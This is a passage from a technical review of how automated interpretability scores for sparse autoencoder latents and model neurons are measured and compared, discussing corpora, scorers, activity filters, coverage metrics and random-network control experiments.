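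Hard negatives could narrow the gap between latents and neurons, because random negatives can miss over-broad descriptions, especially of units that rarely activate. The standard tests in *SAEBench* and EleutherAI's 2024 recipe use random negatives, so they can't measure the size of this effect. The closest evidence is the automated test by Bricken and colleagues, in which latents beat neurons even though a third of the examples showed the unit's top tokens in other contexts. But some of those contexts may also have activated the unit, and the correlation covered all the examples together, so it doesn't isolate the hard ones.

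The rule for finding hard negatives can also favour one side. A dictionary with 131,000 latents will probably contain closer neighbours than a layer with 14,000 neurons, so taking negatives from each unit's nearest neighbour may make the test harder for the latents. One alternative is to rank all inactive texts by their similarity to the activating ones, using the same text-embedding model for both sides. Paulo and colleagues already use a small embedding model for another score, which compares each text with the description.

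Thresholding also creates a problem for neurons because a top-k rule can set a neuron's activation to zero even when it was high. A search for texts with the same tokens will find many such cases, and the scorer would then lose points for accepting texts that the neuron does respond to.

### Corpora, text lengths and prompts

Even when the rules for choosing texts are the same, the corpus may favor either latents or neurons. An SAE is trained on a particular corpus, so its latents may behave differently on another, whereas neurons need no such extra training. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how much the corpus matters for latents. They scored SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. Each condition included 100 to 267 latents and no neurons.

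The Pythia SAE was trained on the Pile, a mixed collection of text. Its average simulation score was 0.71 on the Pile, 0.67 on web text, 0.66 on Wikipedia and 0.57 on computer code. Its detection score, however, rose from 0.66 on the Pile to 0.69 on code. Comparing latents scored on one corpus with neurons scored on another could therefore produce a difference of 0.14 in simulation score that is due to the corpus. The corpus also affects which latents fire often enough to be scored.

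Text length affects what a description can capture. Paulo and colleagues expect their 32-token texts to work badly for latents whose activity depends on a longer stretch. The same should apply to neurons that track a document's subject or structure, so how much short texts disadvantage latents or neurons depends on how many of each rely on longer context.

Many models produce massive activations, unusually large values in a few coordinates, often at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that in Llama 3.1 8B, one direction in the residual stream accounts for 97% of the variance of the activations if the first token is included, and 3% if it isn't. Their SAEs for this model had 62 latents that fired almost exclusively on that token. The texts that activate such a latent most strongly are otherwise unrelated, so the explainer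 would look for a pattern in unrelated passages. Paulo and colleagues discarded the start-of-text token when describing Gemma latents, because they had learned that the SAEs were not trained on it. A comparison that drops this token for latents should also drop it for neurons.

Prompts can favour latents too. The prompt used by van der Ben and colleagues calls the unit an SAE feature and asks for one or two sentences on the pattern common to all the examples. This suits a latent with one meaning. For the neuron that fires on French and on closing brackets, an explainer following this prompt would look for something the two groups share, and its description might fit neither. *NeuronScope* got better predictions by first grouping a neuron's texts by meaning, which suggests that a prompt written for latents would understate how well neurons can be described. Allowing descriptions to include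 several meanings, for both neurons and latents, would remove this handicap.

### Different explainers and scorers

The choice of explainer had little effect on average scores in the one direct comparison by van der Ben and colleagues. Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini each described the same Pythia latents from the same texts, and Gemini Flash scored both sets. The averages were 0.643 and 0.637 for detection, and 0.740 and 0.753 for simulation. However, the two explainers are similarly capable. In their review of earlier work, van der Ben and colleagues report that larger explainers write higher-scoring descriptions and that smaller scorers give lower detection and fuzzing scores.

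Using one model to write and score descriptions might inflate scores if a model finds its own wording easier to apply. *DECODE* (2026) raises this concern about its own design, in which three explainers describe each latent of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B and a Llama model scores all the descriptions. It argues that the bias should be small because the scorer classifies texts rather than judging the descriptions. Results from van der Ben and colleagues support this, since Gemini Flash gave its own descriptions an advantage of only 0.006 in detection and none in simulation.

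Neither study changed the scorer, but a simple calculation shows what a weaker one could do. Suppose a scorer gives the wrong answer on a random share $e$ of texts, in addition to any errors caused by the description. If the balanced accuracy would otherwise be $B$, it becomes

$$B' = \tfrac12 + (1-2e)\left(B-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $e = 0.1$, a score of 0.75 falls to 0.70, and a gap of 0.11 between latents and neurons shrinks to 0.09. Using a weak scorer for both therefore makes a real gap look smaller. Using it only for the neurons can create a gap of 0.05 between units that are equally easy to describe. The calculation assumes that the extra errors are equally common for latents and neurons. A weak scorer might make more errors with long descriptions that have several meanings, which would lower the neurons' scores more.

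A scorer may also predict some activity from the texts without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) sets up a test of this with a small language model trained to predict which tokens activate a unit. The model learns from stored texts for 360 units and predicts activity for 100 others. A second copy learns the same task with the descriptions left blank, so any correlation between its predictions and the actual activity comes from the texts alone. If the stored texts make activity easier to predict for latents than for neurons, latents can score higher even if both have equally useful descriptions.

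### How much the average moves

The table gives the lowest and highest average scores that van der Ben and colleagues found on Pythia-160M when they changed one part of the procedure. Guessing would score 0.5 on detection and fuzzing.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (four) | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.69 | 0.53 to 0.57 |
| Random draw of activating texts (five) | −0.12 to 0.52 | 0.61 to 0.63 | 0.53 to 0.54 |
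| Explainer (two) | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.64 to 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Wording of the description (original and three paraphrases) | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.66 to 0.67 | 0.56 to 0.57 |

Simulation scores had a range of 0.65 between random draws. For one latent, the five draws led to nearly identical descriptions and the detection score stayed at 0.65, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The researchers conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring.

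That can't be the whole explanation if the draws were independent for each latent, because most of the noise would cancel in the average. With 239 latents and the reported spread between them, the average should have a standard error of only about 0.02. Something that affected all the latents in a draw must have changed too. The simulation test is also unusual. The paper describes it as a prediction for every token, but the prompt it prints is for one number per text, which would leave far fewer values to correlate. The large range may therefore reflect this version of the test more than simulation scoring in general.

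The draws also took ten texts at random from each latent's 100 strongest, while the other experiments used the ten strongest. Average detection was 0.62 across the draws, and between 0.64 and 0.67 in three other experiments that appear to share the same basic settings. Sampling from the top 100 instead of using the top ten thus seems to lower average detection by a few hundredths, even though all of these texts are near the top of the range.

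Individual scores are less stable than the averages. The researchers measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, which would be 1 if every latent kept its score in all conditions. For detection it was 0.18 across draws, 0.75 across explainers and 0.82 across paraphrases. The ten or twenty latents with the highest detection scores in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as chance would predict. Examples of "the most interpretable latents" may therefore depend on the draw, even if the average for the whole dictionary is reliable.

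Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that these choices together account for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE does. On Pythia, the type accounts for 2% or less in their table, though the paper's text gives some different percentages. They compare three kinds of SAE that score much alike. Variation from these choices can hide small differences between dictionaries, but it might not hide a large gap between latents and neurons.

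Rerunning one fixed procedure gives much steadier averages. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the automated interpretability test in *SAEBench* five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B, using a different random seed each time. The average over 1,000 latents was 0.839, with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.004 between runs. It was 0.003 or 0.004 for three other SAEs. From this Chanin derives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be significant at the 95% level:

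$$|\Delta|^* = t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 2.78 \times 0.004 \times 1.41 \approx 0.016,$$

where $t$ is the critical value for a standard deviation estimated from five runs. With five runs on each side, the same reasoning gives about 0.006.

Ye and colleagues found a gap of 0.010 between SAE latents and top-10 neurons. This is below the threshold for single runs, so a researcher could not have established it by scoring one layer once.

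Chanin also tested how well the benchmark separates four SAEs with deliberately different designs. The spread in their scores was 1.8 times the fluctuation between checkpoints of the same training run. Chanin compares picking a winner from one checkpoint at this level of noise to tossing a coin.

Shuffling the trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents left the average score at 0.790, because the test uses only the latents' activity, which the encoder determines. An SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the same L0, scored 0.694. This is close to the 0.71 that a scorer would get on this benchmark by rejecting every text, with no understanding of the latents. The trained SAE scored only about 0.10 above the random one. A difference of 0.010 is about a tenth of that gap, so it looks more important than it would on a scale from 0 to 1.

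Judging from these figures, random variation in detection scores should produce a misleading gap of at most about 0.02 or 0.03 when one study scores a few hundred neurons and a few hundred latents in the same way, and less with a thousand of each. If the two scores come from different studies, the ranges in the table add up to about 0.07, and a different rule for choosing top texts could raise the total to roughly 0.1. Both totals assume that every difference points the same way. For simulation scores, a difference in corpus alone could produce a gap of 0.14.

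Paulo and colleagues found detection gaps of 0.11 in the best-matched Gemma comparison and about 0.25 in Llama. These gaps come from one pipeline and are too large to be random variation, but a choice that treats the two kinds of unit differently could still account for part of them. In the invented example, scoring on texts from all ten deciles of the distribution instead of the strongest texts produced a gap of 0.35. Chanin and van der Ben and colleagues scored only latents, so their results do not measure this effect in real neurons.

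## Choosing which units enter the average

An average score describes only the units that the experimenter scored. Most procedures skip units that fire too rarely to supply enough texts. Researchers apply the same rule to neurons and latents, but it removes many latents and hardly any neurons, because latents fire far less often.

### Activity filters and dead latents

Cunningham and colleagues skip a unit if its activation varies within fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments they collect. The fragments contain 3.2 million tokens, so a unit that fires at most once in any fragment must fire on at least one token in 160,000 to be included. This filter can hardly ever exclude a GELU neuron, whose value differs slightly on almost every token, but it can easily exclude a latent, which is zero on most tokens.

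The rule removed the most units from the MLP dictionaries, the ones that can be compared with neurons. If fewer than half the latents qualify in a dictionary twice the size of the layer, the average covers fewer latents than the layer has neurons. Many of the excluded latents were dead, meaning they never fired. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the neurons' nonlinearity leaves much of the activation space unused, so a latent can get stuck pointing at a region where it hardly ever fires. MLP dictionaries had many dead latents even without a sparsity penalty. In the residual stream, a dictionary could have at least four times as many latents as dimensions before any were dead.

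The share of dead latents also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 63% to 81% of the latents in six published transcoders for Gemma 3 models fired at least once on their test text, compared with 97% and 99% in two transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B. They also used two codebases to train one transcoder each for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. Both transcoders had about 262,000 latents, with 64 active per token. On a sample of roughly 200,000 tokens, 259,000 latents fired in one transcoder and 83,000 in the other. Some silent latents may just fire rarely, since the sample is short. Still, an average over the latents that fired would cover 99% of one dictionary and 32% of the other.

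The thresholds differ too.

| Study and purpose | Rule for keeping a unit | Rarest unit that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, scoring | Varies in at least 20 of 50,000 fragments | About 1 token in 160,000 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, counting active latents | Fires more than 10 times in 10 million tokens | About 1 token in 900,000 |
| Paulo and colleagues, intervention scoring | Fires at least 200 times in 10 million tokens | 1 token in 50,000 |

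In the 131,000-latent dictionary that Paulo and colleagues tested, about 30% of latents fired fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, including the 15% that never fired. The researchers report excluding latents with fewer than 200 firings only for intervention scoring, which tests whether a description predicts how changing a latent affects the model's output. They give no minimum for fuzzing and detection, but those tests use 100 activating texts, which a latent that fires fewer than 100 times can't supply. The published medians must therefore exclude the dead latents, and probably exclude many rare ones, though the exact share is unknown.

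### How far the missing latents could move the result

If a share $q$ of latents is missing from an average $S$, and those latents would have averaged $c$, the average for the whole dictionary is

$$S_{\text{all}} = (1-q)\,S + q\,c .$$

The larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary has a median fuzzing score of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for the top 32 neurons. As an illustration, if the 30% of latents with fewer than 200 firings were all left out, and would have scored 0.51, the median for random descriptions, then treating the medians as averages lowers the dictionary's score to $0.7 \times 0.76 + 0.3 \times 0.51 \approx 0.68$. Its lead over the neurons shrinks from 0.14 to about 0.06. The median itself would also fall to about 0.68 if the missing latents all ranked below the others, because it would then be the 29th percentile of the scored latents.

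The missing latents might instead score as well as the rest, which would leave the average at 0.76. They could even score higher, because a latent that fires on a few nearly identical texts may be very easy to describe. If every missing latent scored 1, the average would be 0.83.

This calculation assumes that the filter removes no neurons. Paulo and colleagues don't report how many of their thresholded neurons fired fewer than 200 times, but the average top-32 neuron fires about 22,000 times in 10 million tokens, compared with about 3,300 for the average latent. Some neurons may still fire fewer than 200 times, since firing rates vary.

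Leaving out latents that rarely fire matters less for the smaller dictionary, whose latents fire about as often as the top-32 neurons. Only about 10% of its latents fired fewer than 200 times. If those were included and scored at chance, its fuzzing score would fall from 0.73 to 0.71, and its lead over the neurons from 0.11 to 0.09.

Some evidence suggests that the lower bound for the larger dictionary is too pessimistic. Paulo and colleagues also ran that dictionary on the Pile, where only 15% of latents fired fewer than 200 times. If they applied the 200-firing rule to both corpora, about 18% of the latents eligible on the Pile qualified only there. Had those latents scored at chance, the median detection score would have fallen from 0.74 to about 0.69, but the median on the Pile was 0.76. Latents that are rare on one corpus therefore seem to be about as easy to describe as the others when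 the corpus contains the text they respond to. The 15% that are rare on both corpora remain untested, and if they scored at chance, the fuzzing score would be about 0.72.

Whether dead latents should count depends on the claim. A dead latent adds nothing to the reconstruction and needs no description, so giving it a chance-level score penalises the dictionary for something harmless. But if some latents are dead and 70% of the live ones are interpretable, it is false to claim that 70% of the dictionary's latents are interpretable. Excluding a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens is harder to defend, because that latent does contribute to the reconstruction.

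### Averages per latent and per activation

Scores for a dictionary usually give every latent equal weight. Another option is to give every firing equal weight. If unit $i$ has score $S_i$ and fires $n_i$ times, the two averages over $N$ units are

$$\bar S_{\text{unit}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i S_i, \qquad \bar S_{\text{firing}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i S_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

The per-latent average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary, while the per-activation average is the expected score of a firing picked at random from the text. Someone studying what a model does on a particular sentence will mostly see latents that fire often, so the per-activation average better represents what they encounter.

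The per-latent and per-activation averages can differ a lot when a few latents do most of the firing. In one of the Gemma 3 4B transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, about 13% of the live latents closely copy a neuron, and these account for 64% of all firings. If these latents scored 0.65 on average and the others 0.80, the per-latent average would be 0.78 and the per-activation average 0.70. With the scores swapped, the per-latent average would be 0.67 and the per-activation average 0.75. A dictionary that packs several unrelated meanings into a few frequent latents could get a high per-latent average even if most of its activity on any token were hard to interpret.

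Weighting units by how often they fire makes the filter for rare latents almost irrelevant. In the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary, the 15% of latents that fire between 1 and 199 times in 10 million tokens produce at most 4 million firings. The whole dictionary produces about 430 million, with an average of 43 active latents per token. The rare latents account for less than 1% of the firings, so scoring them all at chance would lower the per-activation average by about 0.002. The weighting might still change the gap between neurons and latents, because frequent latents may score lower than rare ones, and the same could be true of neurons. The published comparisons of latents with top-k neurons weight each unit equally, so they don't show whether the gap would change.

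### Activity that no latent describes

Neurons account for an MLP block exactly. Apart from a constant, its output is the sum of what the neurons write, so each part of the output belongs to some neuron, even if nobody can describe that neuron well. A dictionary only approximates the layer:

$$x = \hat x + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\hat x$ is the reconstruction and $\varepsilon$ is the error. No latent describes $\varepsilon$, so an interpretability score ignores it.

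Reconstruction error can substantially worsen the model's predictions. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss, so the loss rose by $\ln(40/25) \approx 0.47$ nats per token. Even if every latent had a perfect description, those descriptions would not cover the information lost in reconstruction.

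Thresholded neurons also leave out part of the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for always predicting the average. It was above 1 for top-k neurons in Gemma 3 4B, which they think is due to a normalisation step that follows the MLP block in this model. After they trained a linear map to correct the thresholded output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, even though the corrected output still left more variance unexplained than the transcoders did. Unexplained variance and prediction loss can therefore rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

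A score should come with a measure of how much of the layer the scored units cover. If $U$ is the set of units that were eligible for scoring and $\hat x_U$ is the reconstruction from those units alone, two suitable measures are

$$C_{\text{var}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x_U\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2}, \qquad C_{\text{loss}} = \frac{L_0 - L_U}{L_0 - L}.$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average activation vector, $L$ is the model's normal loss, $L_U$ is its loss when $\hat x_U$ replaces the layer, and $L_0$ is its loss when zeros replace the layer. The set $U$ should contain all eligible units, because a sample of a few hundred will cover very little. The experimenter also has to rebuild the activations from the whole set at once, because the shares that single latents cover don't add up to the share that the set covers. Suppose an activation has length 2 and two latents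 with the same direction each supply 1. With zero as the baseline, either latent alone leaves a squared error of $1^2$ out of $2^2$, so it covers 75%, but together they cover 100%.

The share of loss covered can make a reconstruction of the residual stream look better than it is, because removing the whole stream ruins the model. If $L_0$ for Pythia-70M were 7 nats (an invented figure), the reconstruction that raised perplexity from 25 to 40 would cover 88% of the loss. The rise in loss should therefore be reported with the share.

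A stricter test of coverage is to measure how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the descriptions remain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token, on one MLP block of Pythia-160M. Replacing the block with the transcoder raised the model's loss to that of a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through training. They then had Llama 3 8B predict each latent's activation from its description and the text, rescaled the predictions to match the distribution of that latent's true activations, and fed them to the rest of the model. With all latents simulated, the loss was about the same as with the block's output set to zero, so by this measure the descriptions covered almost nothing of what the block does.

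False alarms were the main reason that replacing latents with predictions from their descriptions damaged the model. Using the descriptions, the scorer correctly rejected about 80% of inactive cases. Even at 99%, it would wrongly switch on about 330 latents on every token, ten times the number that are really active. Latents with higher detection scores had fewer false alarms, and replacing the best-scoring latents damaged the model less than replacing a random set of the same size. Reporting coverage for only the best-scoring units therefore overstates what the whole dictionary can do. The test is hard on descriptions because a small model has to predict tens of thousands of latents on each token. Paulo and Belrose didn't run it on neurons, so it doesn't show which kind of unit would do better.

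### Showcase examples and small samples

Papers often illustrate an average with a few individual units, and how researchers find those units affects the impression they give. Cunningham and colleagues present a latent that fires on apostrophes and mainly promotes a following "s". They found it by running a test sentence and ranking the latents by their activation on an apostrophe. The top latent mostly read a residual-stream coordinate with unusually large values, the next fired on apostrophes after "O", as in "O'Brien", and the one they present ranked below both. They used the same sentence to find a matching residual-stream coordinate, skipping three with unusually large values. They describe this search openly, but a pair of examples found this way can't show how often latents are cleaner than coordinates.

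The same researchers list the first five latents in the dictionary's arbitrary order. This avoids favouring good examples, but five units are too few to estimate an average, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean simulation score of these five runs from about −0.04 to 0.66. Paulo and colleagues show eight latents, chosen at random from those strongly active on four tokens of one sentence, with detection and fuzzing scores between 0.56 and 0.95. This method favours latents that fire often, so the examples are closer to a per-activation sample than to a random draw from the dictionary.

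Random samples also need to be large enough to support the claim. Korznikov and colleagues built displays of activating texts for 20 random neurons of their sparse model. Even if all 20 had a single clear meaning, up to 14% of the model's neurons could lack one, at the 95% confidence level. Displays like these help readers see what a score of 0.87 looks like, but they can't replace it.

The simplest remedy is to draw units at random from the full list before applying any filter, and to report how many the filter then removes. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* gives most of this information. The researchers drew 150 latents, 50 from each of three frequency bands between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, and 141 passed a further screen for density and sparsity. Of these, 61 (43%) did better than chance on the intruder test. The share would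 be 41% if the nine removed latents counted as failures. Neither figure applies to the 20% of latents that fire least often or the 40% that fire most often, because the draw excluded them.

Even when units are drawn at random, one group of easily interpreted units can drive the result. In an earlier, broader sample from the same study, latents' stability and interpretability were linked, partly because some latents detect a single amino acid and so are both stable and interpretable by construction. Latents that fire on a single word could have a similar effect in a language model, so it helps to report the average with and without them.

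For the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary, a draw of 300 latents would include about 90 that fire fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and about 45 of those would never fire. If the experimenter reports these counts and the average for the other 210, readers can work out the bounds. Drawing 300 neurons in the same way would show whether the filter removes any of them.

A per-activation average needs its own sample. In a random sample of 300 live latents from the Gemma 3 4B transcoder, only about 39 would be among the frequent latents that produce 64% of the firings, so the weighted average would depend heavily on those 39. Sampling random firings and averaging the scores of the latents behind them estimates the per-activation average directly.

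## Control runs with random networks, dictionaries and explanations

The average score of a well-drawn sample of latents still needs a baseline. A high average could reflect what the network has learned, but ordinary text is full of recurring words and topics, so a dictionary might also find readable units in a network that has learned nothing. To tell these cases apart, researchers replace one part of the procedure with something random and score the result in the same way.

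| Control | Random part | Learned parts | What a high score would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random description | The description | Network and dictionary | The scorer or the choice of texts |
| Untrained dictionary | The dictionary | Network | Sparsity and the dictionary's form |
| Randomised network | The network's weights | Dictionary | The text and the dictionary's training |
| Partly frozen dictionary | The encoder or the decoder | Network and the rest of the dictionary | Whatever the free part can learn |

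Random guessing is a weak baseline, though it is the usual one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that it does not separate structure that the model computes from structure already present in the input, and recommends comparing the model with randomised networks of the same architecture. Its experiments use probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations. In one experiment, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks.

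### Random descriptions and untrained dictionaries

Paulo and colleagues gave their scorer random descriptions, unrelated to the latent being scored. The median score was 0.51 for both fuzzing and detection, and −0.02 for simulation. Fuzzing and detection scores varied more than they would if the scorer were guessing. With random guesses on 200 texts, the middle half of the scores would lie between about 0.48 and 0.52. The middle half actually ran from 0.45 to 0.57 for fuzzing and from 0.45 to 0.58 for detection, probably because a random description sometimes happens to fit the texts that activate a latent, or fits the inactive texts better.

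The median top-32 neuron in Gemma 2 9B has a detection score of 0.59, so nearly half of these neurons score below 0.58. A quarter of random descriptions score above 0.58. In the larger dictionary for the same model, three quarters of the latents score at least 0.63.

In their appendix, Paulo and colleagues also scored an untrained dictionary. It has 131,072 random encoder directions, uses the same directions in the decoder, and keeps only the 50 most active latents on each token. It has as many latents as the larger trained dictionary, and nearly the same L0 and mean density. Its median scores were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for the trained dictionary.

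This is good evidence that rare firing alone doesn't produce high scores in this test. A scorer can easily reject random texts for a rare latent, but it also has to recognise the activating ones, and a random direction rarely gives the explainer a pattern to describe. The control is weaker if the activations share a large common component, because the latents that happen to point along it will be among the top 50 on most tokens. The two dictionaries would then have the same mean density but very different firing rates for individual latents. Chanin's SAE with random weights, which had the same L0 as a trained one, also scored close to what a scorer would get by rejecting every text.

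The top-32 neurons in Gemma score somewhat better than the untrained dictionary. Those in Llama 3.1 8B score about the same as that dictionary, although Paulo and colleagues seem to have built it for Gemma. Taken literally, this would mean that Llama's neurons are no easier to describe than random directions, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Ye and colleagues for the same model.

The untrained dictionary also did badly on intervention scoring. For this test, the researchers activate a latent while the model generates text, then measure how much that text raises the probability the scorer assigns to the latent's description. They adjust the strength of each intervention so that it changes the model's predictions by a fixed amount, because a strong enough intervention can make any latent's effect look simple. Latents from the trained dictionary scored higher than random ones,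 especially under strong interventions. Random latents had no interpretable effect on the output, even in late layers.

### Dictionaries trained on randomised networks

Heap and colleagues trained new SAEs on networks whose weights they had randomised, whereas a control with an untrained dictionary leaves the network intact. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with four altered versions.

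| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | The model's own values before training | The model's own values before training |
| Noise control | New random noise for every token in the text | Learned |

Heap and colleagues made the two re-randomised versions by drawing each weight matrix from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained matrix. This keeps the overall size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. All the SAEs were trained on the residual stream with 100 million tokens, and had 64 latents per dimension, with 32 active on each token. Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 latents from each SAE. They report the fuzzing score as an AUC, the probability that the scorer is more confident about a correctly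 marked text than about a wrongly marked one.

In Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained model and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The noise control has the trained weights, but a token gets a different random vector each time it occurs, so no latent can learn to respond to that token. Its low scores show that not every trained dictionary does well on the test. In the randomised versions, each token keeps the same vector wherever it occurs, and this seems to be enough for high scores.

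Heap and colleagues report relatively low scores for the randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70M, but the gap between randomised and trained versions narrows as models grow. Scores rose with model size for every version except the noise control, and the researchers think they rose because larger SAEs have more specific latents. The average latent fires on 0.1% of tokens in the SAEs for Pythia-70M and on 0.012% in those for Pythia-6.9B, so part of the rise could also come from random texts being easier to reject for rarer latents.

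The size of the dictionary may also explain the gap in small models. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. An SAE for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 latents, enough for several per token, while one for Pythia-70M has 32,768. If the easiest way to get a readable latent from a random network is to assign it to one token, the smaller SAE can do this for fewer tokens. Heap and colleagues did not test this explanation.

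They did test whether latents respond to single tokens. For each latent, they took the texts that activate it most and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t .$$

The entropy of a latent's activation across words is 0 if it fires only on "papers", and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if its activation is spread evenly over four words. In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents with higher entropy tended to have lower scores. The trained model also had latents with high entropy and high scores, which fire on many different words that fit one description.

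Even a latent for a single word can get a bad description. One latent from a fully re-randomised network fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the name of a lighting company and in "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as firing on nouns for people or entities that have authority over something.

Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token latents when they randomised their one-layer model. Other latents seemed to fire on arbitrary subsets of recognisable contexts, such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could make little sense of them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens in the text.

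Heap and colleagues discuss an earlier study of chess, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because many concepts in language are rare and correspond to particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

### Dictionaries with frozen parts

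*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *Sparse Transformer*, uses a trained network but restricts what the dictionary can learn. Its main experiments use SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Each baseline restricts either the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, or the decoder, which determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The "frozen decoder" baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values while the encoder learns. The "frozen encoder" baseline fixes the encoder directions at random values and learns only the decoder and the activation thresholds. In the "soft-frozen decoder" baseline, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

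The table gives results for SAEs with an L0 of 160 that keep the most active latents across a batch of tokens. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a concept, such as the language of a text. Editing measures whether altering latents changes one fact in the model's output without changing related facts.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
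| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract claims that the baselines match trained SAEs, but it compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline matches it on all of them. The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the 0.73 for editing from the soft-frozen one. Across three seeds and several layers and models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

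To score interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 random live latents from each dictionary, using up to 15 of the texts that activated each latent most. It then used each description to classify 50 texts that activated the latent and 50 random texts that did not. The average score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The researchers ran this test only once, and a difference of 0.02 between samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

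The frozen encoder did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so its average is at most about $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$. This baseline is the most relevant to the interpretability score, because the score depends only on when a latent fires, and the encoder controls that. The soft-frozen SAE's encoder is trained freely, so it can learn to fire on meaningful texts whatever the decoder does. Its high score therefore shows that the score is insensitive to the decoder's directions, which fits Chanin's finding that shuffling those directions among the latents left the average unchanged.

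The 0.8 limit is also less strict than it sounds. Let $d_0$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ a useful direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The latent may move to

$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,f,$$

which is 37 degrees from its starting point and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to $f$. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary direction has almost no chance of lying within the region that any of the latents can reach. That is true, but a latent can still acquire a large component along that direction. Their stricter limits of 0.90 and 0.95 lowered the variance explained to 0.73 and 0.69, but they report no interpretability scores for those settings.

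In a separate experiment in the same paper, the researchers tested whether a dictionary that reconstructs activations well has also found the right directions. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every sample, recovered 99.9%. When the directions differed widely in frequency, as in real text, this fourth kind recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, largely the most common ones. Another test is whether two dictionaries trained on the same network find the same latents.

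### Sparse structure that comes from the text

An untrained dictionary on a trained network scores close to chance, but a trained dictionary on a random network can score as well as one on a trained network. These results are compatible if much of what raises the scores is already in the text and a dictionary has to be trained to extract it.

Suppose that each token in a vocabulary of 50,000 has its own vector, which is possible even in a network that has learned nothing. A random direction with a threshold that lets through 0.04% of the vocabulary responds to about 20 unrelated tokens, and no short description will fit them. Training a dictionary can turn that direction towards the vector of one token, such as "papers", and a one-word description is then nearly perfect.

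A random network doesn't destroy this structure. Heap and colleagues explain why with a simple model in which the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$. Here $z$ is a long list of mostly inactive properties of the text, $D$ holds one direction for each property, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. After multiplication by any weight matrix $W$,

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon ,$$

so the output is again a sum of a few directions, now given by $WD$, with the same properties active. A dictionary trained on the output can look for the new directions just as it would have looked for the old ones.

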